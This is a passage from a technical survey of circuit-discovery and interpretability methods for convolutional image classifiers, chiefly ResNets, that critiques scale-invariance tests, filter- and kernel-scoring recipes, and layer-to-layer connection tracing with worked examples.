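where B is the branch's output and S doubles the size of the picture by cropping it to the central 112 × 112 pixels and stretching the crop back to 224 × 224. By the first criterion, enlarging the input's favourite image must make the branch respond more. The ReLU stops a channel from qualifying merely because its branch became less negative. The second criterion requires a mix ratio near 1, so that the output responds about equally to both images. The channel in the table meets both, since 0 is less than 2 and 3/3.5 is about 0.86.

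The 2024 study had a third criterion, the first in reverse: shrinking the branch's favourite image had to make the skip input respond more.

### Which channels qualify

Of the 1,856 channels in the seven blocks, 77 met the two criteria from 2025. Block 3.1 had 46 of them and block 2.1 had 23, about 18% of each block's channels. Block 1.1 had six, block 2.0 had two, and blocks 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1 had none. The examples from block 3.1 include cylinders at various angles, a spotted texture and a complex curve.

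Longon (2024) tested whether overwriting explains the lack of qualifying channels in 3.0, 4.0 and 4.1 by removing the mix ratio criterion, which overwrite channels fail. A fair number of channels in 3.0 then qualified, but only a few in 4.0 and 4.1. One possible reason is that the receptive fields in those last two blocks are close to the size of the whole image, which leaves little room for a larger version of a pattern.

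Neither study counts how many channels would qualify by chance. The first criterion sets no minimum size for the increase, so a channel could qualify even if its skip input responds to dots and its branch to broad stripes. The enlarged dots would only have to activate the branch slightly, and the two favourite images would have to produce similar outputs. A useful control would pair the skip input of one channel with the branch of another and count how many of these pairs qualify. Longon acknowledged in 2024 that the criteria were insufficient and probably let in false positives.

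Photographs offer some further support. For qualifying channels, the nine ImageNet pictures that most activated the skip input never overlapped with the nine that most activated the branch, and the output's top nine often combined pictures from both sets with new ones. But a channel that responds to two unrelated things could produce the same result, and Olah's group found such neurons in InceptionV1.

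The selection is also unstable. In the 2024 study, Longon repeated the test with each channel's top nine photographs in place of the synthetic images, and 23 channels passed both versions. Four of these, channels 3, 7, 15 and 53, were in block 2.0. In 2025, Longon lists only channels 50 and 53 for that block. The 2025 test had one criterion fewer, so channels 3, 7 and 15 should have passed again if their images had stayed the same. Longon warns that results can vary because feature visualisation is partly random. Block 2.0 is also limited evidence, but channel 15 had been the 2024 study's example of a detector for small and large dots.

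### Ablating the selected channels

To connect these channels to behaviour, Longon removed all of a block's qualifying channels and measured ImageNet accuracy on enlarged pictures. The experiment covered blocks 2.1 and 3.1, which had the most qualifying channels. "Scale-robust" recognition here means keeping the right label when pictures are enlarged, which is robustness to a shift in the kind of picture.

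Longon patched the channels after the addition, replacing each selected channel, at every position, with the average of its centre value over the validation set. Both blocks are the last in their stage, so no later block could write to the patched channel. Longon enlarged the pictures in five steps, cropping away 10% to 50% of the width and height and resizing the rest. At 50%, objects appear twice as large as in the full picture at the same resolution.

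For comparison, Longon patched ten random sets per block, each with as many channels as the qualifying set but drawn from those that had not met the criteria. The qualifying channels might simply be more useful for recognition in general, so in 2.1 Longon used only random sets that, when patched, lowered accuracy on normal-size pictures more than the qualifying channels did. Such sets were rare in 3.1, so Longon also accepted sets that left accuracy up to 1% higher than the qualifying channels did. This rarity suggests that the qualifying channels in 3.1 also matter more than most for ordinary recognition.

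The result is the accuracy without the qualifying channels divided by the accuracy without a random set. If enlargement changed both accuracies by the same proportion, this ratio would stay the same at every size. A fall in the ratio, for example from 61/60 (about 1.02) at normal size to 40/41 (about 0.98) on enlarged pictures, means that the qualifying channels have become relatively more important. In both blocks, the ratio was lower at all five enlargements than at normal size. Longon describes the effects as small but consistent.

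### Cause or correlation

Because the experiment intervenes on the network, it is causal evidence that these channels contribute to recognising enlarged pictures. It cannot show whether they do so by combining a small and a large version of a pattern. Longon's patching removed the skip input's feature and the branch's feature together, so a more direct test would patch one at a time. If the proposed circuit is right, removing the skip input's feature should mainly hurt recognition of patterns at the smaller size, and removing the branch's should mainly hurt it at the larger size.

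The choice of random sets may also produce part of the effect. Longon kept random sets that did unusually heavy damage at normal size. Sets picked for an extreme result on one measure tend to be less extreme on another, so these would probably do relatively less damage on enlarged pictures even if scale played no part. That would lower the ratio, which is what Longon found. It is unclear how much of the effect this explains, and the ten trials do not help, because they vary only the random sets, while each block has a single set of qualifying channels.

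Enlarging a picture by cropping also removes its background, sometimes cuts off part of the object, and blurs fine detail. Channels that respond to coarse patterns might matter more on such pictures whether or not they are scale invariant. Comparing them with blurred or cropped pictures at the original size would help separate these explanations. Longon did not test shrunken pictures, although the circuit is supposed to handle both sizes.

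The ablation also tests only necessity, and it gives weak evidence even for that because the extra damage is small. Nobody has shown that the qualifying channels are sufficient for scale-tolerant recognition, and the studies don't trace the circuit through the weights. Longon notes that if the skip input and the branch contain the same pattern at two sizes, the connections that build them should also be scaled copies of each other. Olah and colleagues found such connections in InceptionV1, where the same arrangement of weights turns small curves into a small circle and large curves into a large one. Similar evidence in ResNet18 would be much stronger than the ablation results.

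### Evidence from other networks

Longon's results all come from one set of trained weights for the smallest standard ResNet. Work on other networks suggests that residual streams may not be the main source of scale invariance. In *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) measured how well the activations of ResNet50 and InceptionV3 indicate an object's scale. This information peaked in the middle layers and fell near the output, where the networks became scale-invariant. Longon's qualifying channels are mostly in the middle of ResNet18, so if ResNet18 behaves similarly, it gains much of its scale invariance after them.

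Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond neural predictivity*, tested whether units keep the same preference for curved shapes when the shapes change size, as neurons in one visual area of the macaque brain do. Lower scores on their measure mean more invariance. ResNet18's best layer scored 0.754, compared with 0.609 for AlexNet, which has no skip connections, and 0.080 for a model with built-in pooling across sizes. The score is a median over units, so a layer in which 18% of channels are scale invariant could still score poorly. But ResNet18's skip connections evidently did not make most units scale invariant in any layer.

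Other kinds of invariance also vary between network designs. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) reports that the early layers of ResNet50 have far fewer units that respond similarly when a pattern shifts slightly than those of VGG-19, although the two networks are about equally accurate on ImageNet. Longon suggests training two otherwise identical networks from scratch, one with a residual stream and one without, and comparing their accuracy on rescaled images.

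## Finding circuits by scoring filters and kernels

Nobody can test every set of filters, even in ResNet2b. Most methods instead give each filter or kernel a score that estimates how much a behaviour depends on it, and keep the components with the highest scores. The usual recipe, often called top-K, has five steps:

1. Choose a target, such as the logit for one class or the activations of one channel.
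2. Run the network on a concept dataset, a set of example images that defines the behaviour, and score every component.
3. Keep the top fraction K of components, usually in each layer separately.
4. Patch the rest, usually with zeros.
5. Measure how much of the behaviour survives.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applied this recipe to ResNet101 with 50 images per class. Its components are 3,840 channels, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 at four points in the network. The paper describes these points as the outputs of the residual blocks, but the widths match the ends of the four stages, and the network's 33 blocks have 32,512 output channels in total. A circuit with K = 0.4 therefore keeps 40% of the channels at the end of each stage and leaves the rest of the network in place. Finding one class's circuit took about a second on one graphics card. This speed is the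 recipe's main advantage, but changing a few example images can change the circuit.

### Four scores

Mean activation is the simplest score. It averages the size of a channel's activations over all positions and example images:

S(c) = average of |a_c|

A channel can be very active without affecting the target, so a second score multiplies the activation by the gradient of the target t:

S(c) = average of |a_c × ∂t/∂a_c|

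If the gradient (the rate at which t changes with the activation) stayed constant as a_c went to zero, setting a_c to zero would change t by exactly a_c × ∂t/∂a_c. The score therefore estimates the effect on t of removing the activation. One forward and one backward pass per image produce the scores for all components.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the target and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each channel contributed. In its basic form, channel c receives

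R_c = Σ_k (a_c w_ck / Σ_j a_j w_jk) R_k

where w_ck is the weight from channel c to unit k in the next layer, and R_k is the relevance that k has already received. Relevance has a sign, and each layer's total equals the value of the target. (The score that Anani and colleagues call relevance is gradient-based.)

The fourth score ranks a layer's channels by activation on each image separately, then combines the ranks, for example by averaging them. This prevents one image with extreme activations from dominating the result.

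Suppose three filters feed a logit directly, and each filter has one activation per image. In the table, the most active filter on an image gets rank 3.

| Filter | Weight | Activations on three images | Mean activation | Gradient × activation | Relevance | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.67 |
| B | 3 | 1, 4, 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 2.33 |
| C | −5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 10 | −10 | 2 |
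| Order | | | A, B, C | C, B, A | B, A, C | B, C, A |

The full network's logits on the three images are 5, 2 and 2. A circuit of the two filters with the highest relevance, A and B, returns 15, 12 and 12. It would score well on circuit-class accuracy because it omits C, which lowers the class logit, but it is unfaithful on every image. Gradient times activation selects B and C, which return −7, 2 and 2. That circuit matches the full network on two images but is badly wrong on the first, where A mattered.

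Relevance propagation also needs a rule for splitting a channel's relevance between the skip and the branch at a residual addition. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) compares splitting it equally with splitting it in proportion to each path's contribution. If the skip delivers 3 and the branch adds 1, the branch receives 50% of the relevance under the first rule and 25% under the second. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) reports that adding the two paths' contributions back together at the block's input produces artifacts if their magnitudes differ, and normalises them first. A branch filter's score therefore depends partly on the convention chosen for handling the two paths.

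In Anani and colleagues' ResNet101 experiments, the choice of score made little difference on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The best circuits reached 83% circuit-class accuracy with relevance, 81% with rank and 80% with activation, all at K = 0.7 and with an uncertainty of about two points. All three slightly exceeded the full network's 78% because they corrected some of its mistakes, which doesn't make them more faithful to it. Anani and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of larger circuits to competing or spurious features. The accuracies for all three scores are optimistic, because the circuits were tested on the same images used to find them and K was the value that gave the highest accuracy.

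The scores differed much more on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers tend to mislabel. It tests robustness to changes in the kind of picture. The relevance circuits reached 60%, compared with 24% for rank and 20% for activation.

### Circuit pruning for a single feature

The version of the recipe that preserves a single feature comes from Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. Their target is usually the channel that one filter produces, anywhere in the network. They look for a circuit f̂ that minimises the total change in the target's activations f over the example images,

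Σᵢ |f(xᵢ) − f̂(xᵢ)|

while keeping at most κ components. Every weight must either retain its trained value or become zero. Pruning for efficiency usually involves retraining the remaining weights after each cut, but retraining could build a circuit that the original network never had.

Their components are kernels, because they wanted to draw circuits as diagrams with filters as the nodes and kernels as the connections. They compared three gradient-based scores from the pruning literature, replacing the training loss with the target feature:

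- ActGrad is gradient times activation, applied to the map that a single kernel produces before the filter adds its kernels together.
- SNIP multiplies each weight in the kernel by the gradient for that weight and averages the absolute values.
- FORCE applies SNIP repeatedly, removing some kernels each time and rescoring the rest in the smaller network. Hamblin and colleagues used ten rounds, each keeping the same fraction of kernels. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 would mean keeping about half in each round.

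As a baseline, they also scored each kernel by the average size of its weights. This score doesn't depend on the images, and it depends on the target only in that kernels with no connection to the target score zero.

ActGrad and SNIP are closely related. A kernel's output is linear in its weights, so for one image, the sum of weight times gradient over the kernel equals the sum of activation times gradient over its output map. The two scores differ only in where they take absolute values and what they average over.

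The networks, all trained on ImageNet, were AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a second AlexNet trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. The penalty lowered that network's accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each network, the group chose 60 random filters from the third convolutional layer onwards, scored the kernels on 2,000 images and built circuits at 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the kernels that could affect the target. They then measured the correlation between the circuit's activations and the original ones.

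The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places, and all of them beat weight size. In a larger test of the 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet, every filter in the penalised version kept a correlation above 0.99 with half its kernels removed. With 20% or fewer of the kernels kept, results varied widely between filters. A few filters were preserved even at 0.1%, while others degraded quickly.

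One filter in AlexNet's third layer had 12,864 kernels leading to it, but a circuit of only 13 produced activations highly correlated with the filter's original ones. The circuit was small enough for the group to diagram the whole computation back to the pixels. The filter depended mainly on a magenta dot at the middle right of its field of view, although its feature visualisation suggested something far more complex. This is the method's best explanatory result, because the diagram gives a specific account of the filter that anyone can test on new images.

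Correlation is a weaker test than faithfulness. A circuit whose activations are all a tenth of their original size still has a correlation of 1. A circuit with every sign reversed also scores 1, because Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute value of the correlation. Either circuit carries the same information about the pictures as the original, but would pass the wrong values to later layers.

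The smallest circuits also often fail to connect the image to the target. In the penalised AlexNet, 81% of the ActGrad circuits that kept 0.1% of kernels had no unbroken path between the two, compared with 30% at 0.5% and 6% at 1%. Other circuits included kernels that received nothing from the image or had no path to the target, so they had fewer working kernels than their nominal size.

The circuit also depends on how much of each layer is kept. Hamblin and colleagues ranked the kernels of all layers together, and at 10% of kernels the penalised AlexNet's circuits kept almost the whole first layer. After they rescaled the scores within each layer to a common range, the circuits kept only about 35–60% of it. Rescaling helped some features and harmed others. Anani and colleagues instead keep the same fraction of every layer. This prevents one layer from making up most of the circuit but assumes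 that every layer needs the same fraction, which they list as a limitation.

ResNet18 is the only one of the five networks with residual blocks, and it appears only in the comparison of scores on 60 filters. The 13-kernel circuit and all of Hamblin and colleagues' findings about particular images come from AlexNet. There is therefore little evidence that features in a residual classifier have small circuits of this kind.

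### Subcircuits for particular images

Because the scores depend on the example images, different images can yield different circuits for the same filter. Hamblin and colleagues used this to study polysemantic filters, which respond to apparently unrelated things. If a filter responds to cats and cars because they share a feature, the same circuit should respond to both. If the filter combines two separate detectors, a circuit found using cat images should lose the response to cars.

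Their main example is a filter in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They scored the kernels separately on each group of pictures and built circuits with between 50% and 0.5% of the kernels. As the circuits shrank, each stopped responding to the other group's pictures well before it stopped responding to its own. The two circuits used mostly the same kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers. As a control, they mixed the pictures, split them at random and repeated the search. The two resulting circuits overlapped heavily and behaved similarly. They also separated a filter for monkey faces and written text in the same way.

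The control makes this good evidence that the separation follows the content of the pictures. The result does not show that most polysemantic filters separate, because the group looked for filters whose top-activating pictures already formed clusters in their layer's activations.

They also split a filter that looked like a detector for concentric circles. A circuit found using one arc still responded to that arc at different sizes but no longer responded to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, found for another angle, shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. Right-angled corners inhibited the filter, and the circuits for different corners were similarly distinct. The filter thus seems to respond to circles by combining separate detectors for their parts with others that inhibit it when corners are present.

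### What later work kept

*PURE* (2024) also assumes that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, but it uses the circuits to find the meanings. It scores lower-layer neurons on each of the images that most activate the target neuron, then groups the images by those scores. Each group defines a "virtual" neuron with one circuit. Hamblin and colleagues had grouped the images before finding the circuits, using activations in the target's own layer.

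Anani and colleagues cite Hamblin's work as one source of the standard top-K method. Like Hamblin, they score components on example images and do not retrain the network, but they select whole channels instead of kernels, and look for the circuit for a class instead of a single feature. Their circuits are coarser because a channel that serves two purposes must be kept or removed whole, while a kernel circuit can keep only the inputs relevant to one purpose.

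Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, narrow the target to the network's decision on a single picture. They first train a small network to find a mask that hides as much of the picture as possible while preserving the classifier's label and internal activations. They then run the masked picture through the classifier and keep the k channels in each layer with the most energy,

E_c = √(sum of squared activations in channel c)

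A connection from channel s to channel d gets the score

(sum of the absolute weights in the kernel) × E_s

Suhail and colleagues also use gradients to mark the channels and connections that most affect the output. Connection-based methods take this layer-to-layer tracing further. The formula for scoring connections includes only kernels, so an identity skip, which has no kernel, gets no score.

They tested the masks on ResNet18, MobileNet-V3, ConvNeXt-Small, EfficientNet, a vision transformer and a small network for handwritten digits. They show only one circuit, for ResNet18 on a picture of an Entlebucher, a breed of dog. The mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the network's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They write that the resulting circuit suffices for the prediction, but they did not check this by patching the other channels. The rise in confidence is evidence only about the pixels,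 because the whole network was still running.

### Channels that share an index

Separate budgets for each layer cause a problem in residual networks, where identity skips connect channels with the same index in neighbouring blocks. A search that scores blocks separately can keep a channel in one block and cut it in the next.

Suppose a stage has two blocks and four channels, and the budget allows two channels per block. The search keeps channels 1 and 2 in the first block and channels 2 and 3 in the second. If the researcher zeroes the other channels after each addition, only channel 2 carries values through both blocks. The second block's branch can read channel 1, but that channel is zeroed after the second addition. Channel 3 leaves the stage with only what the second branch wrote to it.

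If each block chose channels independently, a channel would survive n blocks with probability Kⁿ. With K = 0.7, that is 49% for the two blocks of a ResNet18 stage but about 0.03% for the 23 blocks of ResNet101's third stage. The choices are probably correlated, because neighbouring blocks receive similar streams, so more channels should survive.

If the researcher zeroes only branch outputs instead, the skip connections still carry the excluded channels forward. In an example from *Asymptotic Soft Filter Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), a branch loses half of its 256 filters, but the block still outputs 256 channels.

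People who prune networks for speed met this problem first, because mismatched channels also break the software. *Leveraging Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that adding two sets of channels with different indices produces a larger set than either. In the example above, adding channels 1 and 2 to channels 2 and 3 gives three channels. Pruning research offers several remedies:

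- Prune only inside the branches and leave the blocks' outputs alone. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) still does this for ResNets with 50, 56 and 110 layers.
- Give all the blocks of a stage the same mask. *C2S2* (2019) explains why one cut forces the others: removing an output channel of the last block removes it from that block's input, and so from the output of the block before, back through the stage.
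- Let the masks differ and handle unmatched channels separately, as *Structured Pruning of Neural Networks with Budget-Aware Regularization* (2018) does with a special block that passes them through.
- Insert a 1 × 1 convolution that maps one block's remaining channels onto those of the next. *Flash-VAED* (2026) does this in video decoders.

The last remedy adds weights that the original network lacked, so it is unsuitable for finding circuits. Pruning only inside branches keeps the channels aligned, but every circuit then includes the whole residual stream.

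A shared mask gives the clearest definition of removal, but it needs a joint score. *Group Fisher Pruning for Practical Network Compression* (2021) derives one using the chain rule. The gradient for a shared mask is the sum of the gradients for its copies, so if the copies in two blocks have gradients of 2 and −2, the sum is 0, even though each block's separate score would be large. Using a shared mask also assumes that a channel carries the same feature throughout the stage. In the channels that Longon classed as overwrite, the feature after a block can differ from the feature before it, and a shared mask can only keep or remove both features together.

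Anani and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by choosing channels only at the end of each stage. A projection separates each set of channels from the next, so their indices do not need to match.

Biases cause a similar but smaller problem. After Hamblin and colleagues removed all of a filter's kernels, its bias (the constant it adds to its output) still reached later layers. They removed such filters completely before drawing a diagram. This affected only circuits with less than 10% of the kernels, and the effect was usually small. It may be larger in residual networks. *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (2026) argues that a branch stripped of most of its inner filters does little except add a constant from batch normalisation to the stream. The constant shifts the values that later layers receive, and the next ReLU may erase some of them. HOPE avoids this by removing the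 whole branch and keeping the skip.

### Redundant and cancelling filters

All these scores rate components one at a time in the complete network, but the recipe then removes many of them together. Suppose two filters detect whiskers, with activations a and b, and the target is

t = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

If a and b are both 0.8, then t is 1. A small change in either leaves t at 1, so both gradients are zero and both filters score zero. Removing one lowers t only to 0.8, but removing both lowers it to 0. A search that scores the filters once will discard both and lose the behaviour.

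Filters that cancel each other out cause the opposite error. If one filter always adds 5 to the target and another always subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing. The absolute value of gradient times activation is 5 for each, so both can end up in the circuit even though together they contribute nothing. A signed score keeps the first and cuts the second, which raises the target by 5. Such pairs can occur in residual networks because a later branch can subtract what an earlier one added to the same channel.

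Repeated scoring can help with redundancy. In the whisker example, removing the first filter raises the second filter's gradient from 0 to 1 and its score from 0 to 0.8. This works only if the search doesn't remove both filters in the same round. FORCE rescores in this way but did no better than scores computed once. Hamblin and colleagues note that each round estimates the change relative to an already altered network, so errors can accumulate and the circuit can drift from the original feature.

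A more reliable approach is to remove one component, run the reduced network and check the output before removing another. Hadad and colleagues do this with a proof at each step, which is practical for the 72 filters of ResNet2b. For larger networks, scoring components one at a time still takes less computation, but Yan and colleagues found that the contributions of ResNet18's branches are not simply additive, which is a reason to be cautious about these scores.

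## Tracing connections between filters from layer to layer

Scoring filters gives a list of the filters in a circuit, but several mechanisms can fit the same list. Suppose a circuit keeps a stripe detector and a wheel detector in one layer, and a zebra detector and a car detector in the next. The stripe detector probably feeds the zebra detector, and the wheel detector the car detector. But the car detector may also use stripes, perhaps to recognise radiator grilles, and the list would be the same in either case.

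The weights are only part of the evidence that one channel drives another. A kernel with large weights has no effect on a picture where its input channel is zero, and a ReLU can remove whatever the kernel adds. To establish that one channel drives another on a set of pictures, a researcher has to show that the first is active on them and that changing it changes the second. To show that the connection also matters for the network's answer, the researcher has to cut it while leaving everything else running normally.

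### Cross-layer attribution

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, score connections with a method they call cross-layer attribution. For channel m in one layer and channel n in the next, the score is

S(m, n) = average of |a_m| × ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m

where a_m is the activation of m, ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of n's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the average runs over the example pictures. This is activation times gradient again, with a channel in the next layer as the target instead of a class logit.

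The search keeps k channels in each layer. It starts with the k channels in the first layer that have the highest total score over the whole next layer. It then moves up, keeping the k channels in each layer that receive the most from the channels kept in the layer below. On the way back down, it reselects the k channels in each layer that send the most to the channels kept in the layer above. It repeats both passes until the selection stops changing. A channel that is very active on the example pictures but mostly feeds channels outside the circuit drops out on a downward pass.

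The procedure uses no class logit, so the example pictures alone determine what the circuit is for. Rajaram and colleagues wanted circuits for intermediate concepts, which a network may use for several classes or for none in particular. They list the circuit's rigid shape as the method's main limitation, since the researcher fixes the number of channels per layer in advance.

As a first check, they ran the search on InceptionV1 with 100 pictures of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, keeping five channels per layer. The search found all four channels of a car circuit that Olah and colleagues had traced by hand through the weights (detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, and the car detector they feed), along with other channels that respond to cars. Replacing the circuit's activations with those from a picture of a banana changed the network's output on sports cars more than doing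 the same to sets chosen by weight size, by effect on the car logits or at random.

### Cutting connections where the concepts are known

In an ordinary classifier, nobody knows for certain which intermediate concepts the network uses. Rajaram and colleagues therefore built a dataset, CatFish, in which the labels depend on known concepts. Each picture contains two ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 100 × 100 pixels and placed on a plain background, and the label names both, as in "tabby-pajama". They made 20 such classes out of ten ImageNet classes and fine-tuned InceptionV1 to recognise them. They searched the last three layers for each concept's circuit, using 25 pictures that showed the concept twice, such as two tabby cats.

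Their main test, edge pruning, works as follows:

1. Run the picture through the network and save the activations.
2. Set the circuit's channels in its first layer to zero and recompute the second layer.
3. Restore the saved values of all second-layer channels outside the circuit.
4. Run the rest of the network from there.

Step 3 confines the damage to the connections between circuit channels. Everything else in the second layer has its normal value.

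Cutting a concept's circuit in this way greatly lowered accuracy on the classes that contain the concept and slightly raised it on the others. Cutting the most active channels had a much smaller effect, and cutting random channels or those with the largest weights had almost none. When shown a picture of a sports car and a loafer after the sports-car circuit was cut, the network was about equally likely to choose any of the labels that include a loafer. It still recognized the loafer but no longer the sports car, which is good evidence that the circuit carried the sports-car concept in particular.

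The comparison with the most active channels is uneven because cross-layer attribution picks channels that are strongly connected to one another, while the most active channels in two layers may have few connections between them. If so, cutting only the connections between the chosen channels will do less damage to the most active channels, even if they matter just as much to the network. The experiment also used a network trained on pictures with two separate objects and no scenery, where concepts may be easier to separate than in natural photographs.

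### Editing a network against misleading text

Words written on a picture can mislead CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. For example, it tends to mislabel a picture of a red traffic light with "green traffic light" written across it. Rajaram and colleagues used 50 pictures to find a circuit in CLIP that detects text, then removed it by pruning 6% of the edges in the model's third layer. They tested the edited model on 100 other pictures, and accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose from 3% to 87%. This result shows that the edited network as a whole is more robust to changed pixels.

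With only two possible colours, guessing would be right about half the time. The edited model therefore still recognised the light's colour and had not just stopped working. But Rajaram and colleagues tried three layers and many circuit widths. They also give no accuracy for CLIP on ordinary tasks and no result for removing a random set of the same size, so it is unknown how much else the edit damaged.

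The edit is also a weaker test of connections than edge pruning. It sets the circuit's channels to zero in every layer and holds all other channels at their saved values. If the later layers take input only from the circuit's last layer, zeroing the circuit's channels in that layer alone would give the same output, whatever was done to the earlier layers. The result supports the choice of channels in the last layer but doesn't test the path to them.

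InceptionV1 has no skip connections, so CLIP is the only model in these experiments where they could matter. Rajaram and colleagues do not say which version of CLIP's image network they used or how the score treats skip connections. The paper covers these connections only in its drawing of the text circuit, where black lines show residual connections between matching channels.

### Granular Concept Circuits

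One circuit per set of pictures mixes everything the pictures have in common. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, look for many small circuits in a single picture, each for one concept, such as the sky or a flag. They tested the method mainly on ResNet50, along with ResNet101, two other convolutional networks and several transformers. It works forwards from an active channel:

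1. Run the picture and find the root channels, those whose activation is in the top 1% across the whole dataset.
2. Set one root to zero, recompute the next layer and record how much each channel there falls.
3. Keep the connections to channels that fall by an unusually large amount.
4. Of these, keep the connections between channels that respond to similar pictures.
5. Repeat from each channel just added, until no connection passes both tests.

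Step 2 produces the Neuron Sensitivity Score. If channel i in the next layer has activation a_i normally and â_i with the source at zero, then

D_i = max(0, a_i − â_i)

NS_i = D_i / (sum of D_j over all channels j in the next layer)

The threshold in step 3 comes from a statistical method for extreme values, which fits a curve to the upper tail of the scores and places the threshold there. The researcher must choose where the tail begins. Kwon and colleagues tried starting points between the 60th and 95th percentiles and recommend the 90th to 95th, because lower starting points added channels whose removal did little further damage.

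Step 4 uses the Semantic Flow Score. For each channel, they collect the pictures in the dataset that activate it most:

SF = (pictures in both channels' top sets) / (pictures in the source's top set)

If three of the ten images that most strongly activate the source filter are also among the target filter's top ten, the score is 0.3. A connection passes if its score is above the average for the channels in the target layer.

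Each root gives its own circuit. A photograph of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones that Kwon and colleagues describe as sky, flags and a clock. A photograph of a window screen produced 11.

The Neuron Sensitivity Score measures the real effect of setting a channel to zero, while cross-layer attribution estimates it from a gradient. Suppose the source has an activation of a = 2, and there are three possible targets:

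| Target's activation | With a = 2 | With a = 0 | Drop, clipped at zero | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ReLU(2a − 3) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| ReLU(5 − 2a) | 1 | 5 | 0 | −4 |

On the second target, the gradient overstates the effect by a factor of four, because most of the source's activation only brings the target up to its threshold. On the third, the source inhibits the target. Neither method keeps such a connection, since one clips the negative number to zero and the other ranks it last. Both methods would therefore leave out inhibition even when it is part of how a filter works. For example, right-angled corners suppress a circle detector in AlexNet.

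### The skip connection inside the score

*Granular Concept Circuits* treats each residual block in a ResNet as one layer, and its supplement lists the 16 blocks of ResNet50 as the layers. When Kwon and colleagues set a channel to zero after one block, they therefore remove it from both the next block's branch and the skip connection around that branch. They do not discuss how this affects the score.

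With an identity skip, the effect can be large. Suppose channel 7 has an activation of 3 after one block. The next branch adds 1 to channel 7 without using its old value, and it uses channel 7 to raise channel 12 by 1. Setting channel 7 to zero after the first block lowers its value after the next block from 4 to 1, a drop of 3, and lowers channel 12 by 1. The connection from channel 7 to itself therefore gets a score of 0.75, and the connection from channel 7 to channel 12 gets 0.25. The Semantic Flow Score also favours the connection from channel 7 to itself, because a channel that mostly carries its old values forward will respond most strongly to many of the same pictures.

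The circuits that Kwon and colleagues draw for ResNet50 fit this explanation. Channel 861 appears in four successive blocks of the third stage, and channel 1617 in all three blocks of the fourth. The repetition stops at the boundary between the stages, where a projection skip mixes the channels. Channel 450 appears in the last two blocks of the third stage, followed by channels 95, 267, 1374 and 1556 in the next block. Many of the connections may therefore come from the identity skip, with little contribution from the branch's weights. Zeroing only the branch's input, and leaving the skip's value in place, would separate the two contributions.

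The second score is meant to remove connections between channels with unrelated meanings, which Kwon and colleagues call spurious, but it can also remove connections that the network uses. The first score has already shown that the target channel depends on the source. If a curve detector helps to build a dog-head detector, the pictures that activate each most strongly will rarely be the same, and the method will discard the connection between them. The remaining circuits are therefore better suited to showing how a concept persists and changes slightly from block to block than how the network builds one concept out of different ones. In one circuit for a picture of a peacock, the early channels respond to blue tones in general, the next ones to blue scales and textured blue surfaces, and the last to blue patterns on decorative objects.

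### Removing the circuits and their connections

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set the circuits' channels to zero on 100 random ImageNet images and measured the average logit. For comparison, they removed the same number of channels chosen at random, and the same number from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing removed | Random channels removed | Channels outside the circuits removed | Circuits removed |
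|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 16.12 | 6.41 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 14.58 | 6.18 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 19.93 | 12.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 15.88 | 12.95 |

In ResNet50, removing the circuits lowered the logit by 10.76, about seven times the drop from removing random channels. The network clearly needs these channels for its usual output. Kwon and colleagues also conclude that the circuits are faithful, but to show that, they would have to run the circuits with everything else patched. They removed only a small part of the rest, so the experiment doesn't test whether the circuits are sufficient to produce that output.

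The baselines are also too weak to show that the connections explain the damage. The roots were selected from channels that respond unusually strongly to the picture, and removing them would probably do more damage than removing random channels even if no connection had been traced. A fairer baseline would remove equally active channels that the search rejected.

In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues tested connections in the last block of ResNet50. Deleting connections in order of their sensitivity score steadily lowered performance, and adding them in the same order raised it. The scores of Rajaram and colleagues gave slightly steeper curves in the same test, so the older, gradient-based ranking seems to find the most influential connections a little sooner. Kwon and colleagues reply that their method separates the concepts, which a single circuit cannot do, and that deleting connections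 by their own scores eventually caused a larger drop.

Having separate circuits for the features in a picture lets a researcher change each one independently, which a single circuit for the whole picture would not allow. For example, ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Setting a circuit for soccer-ball features to zero raised the logit for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations of a circuit for features of the dog. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, but this shows that the diagrams are readable, not that the network computes what they depict.

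### Pruning connections directly

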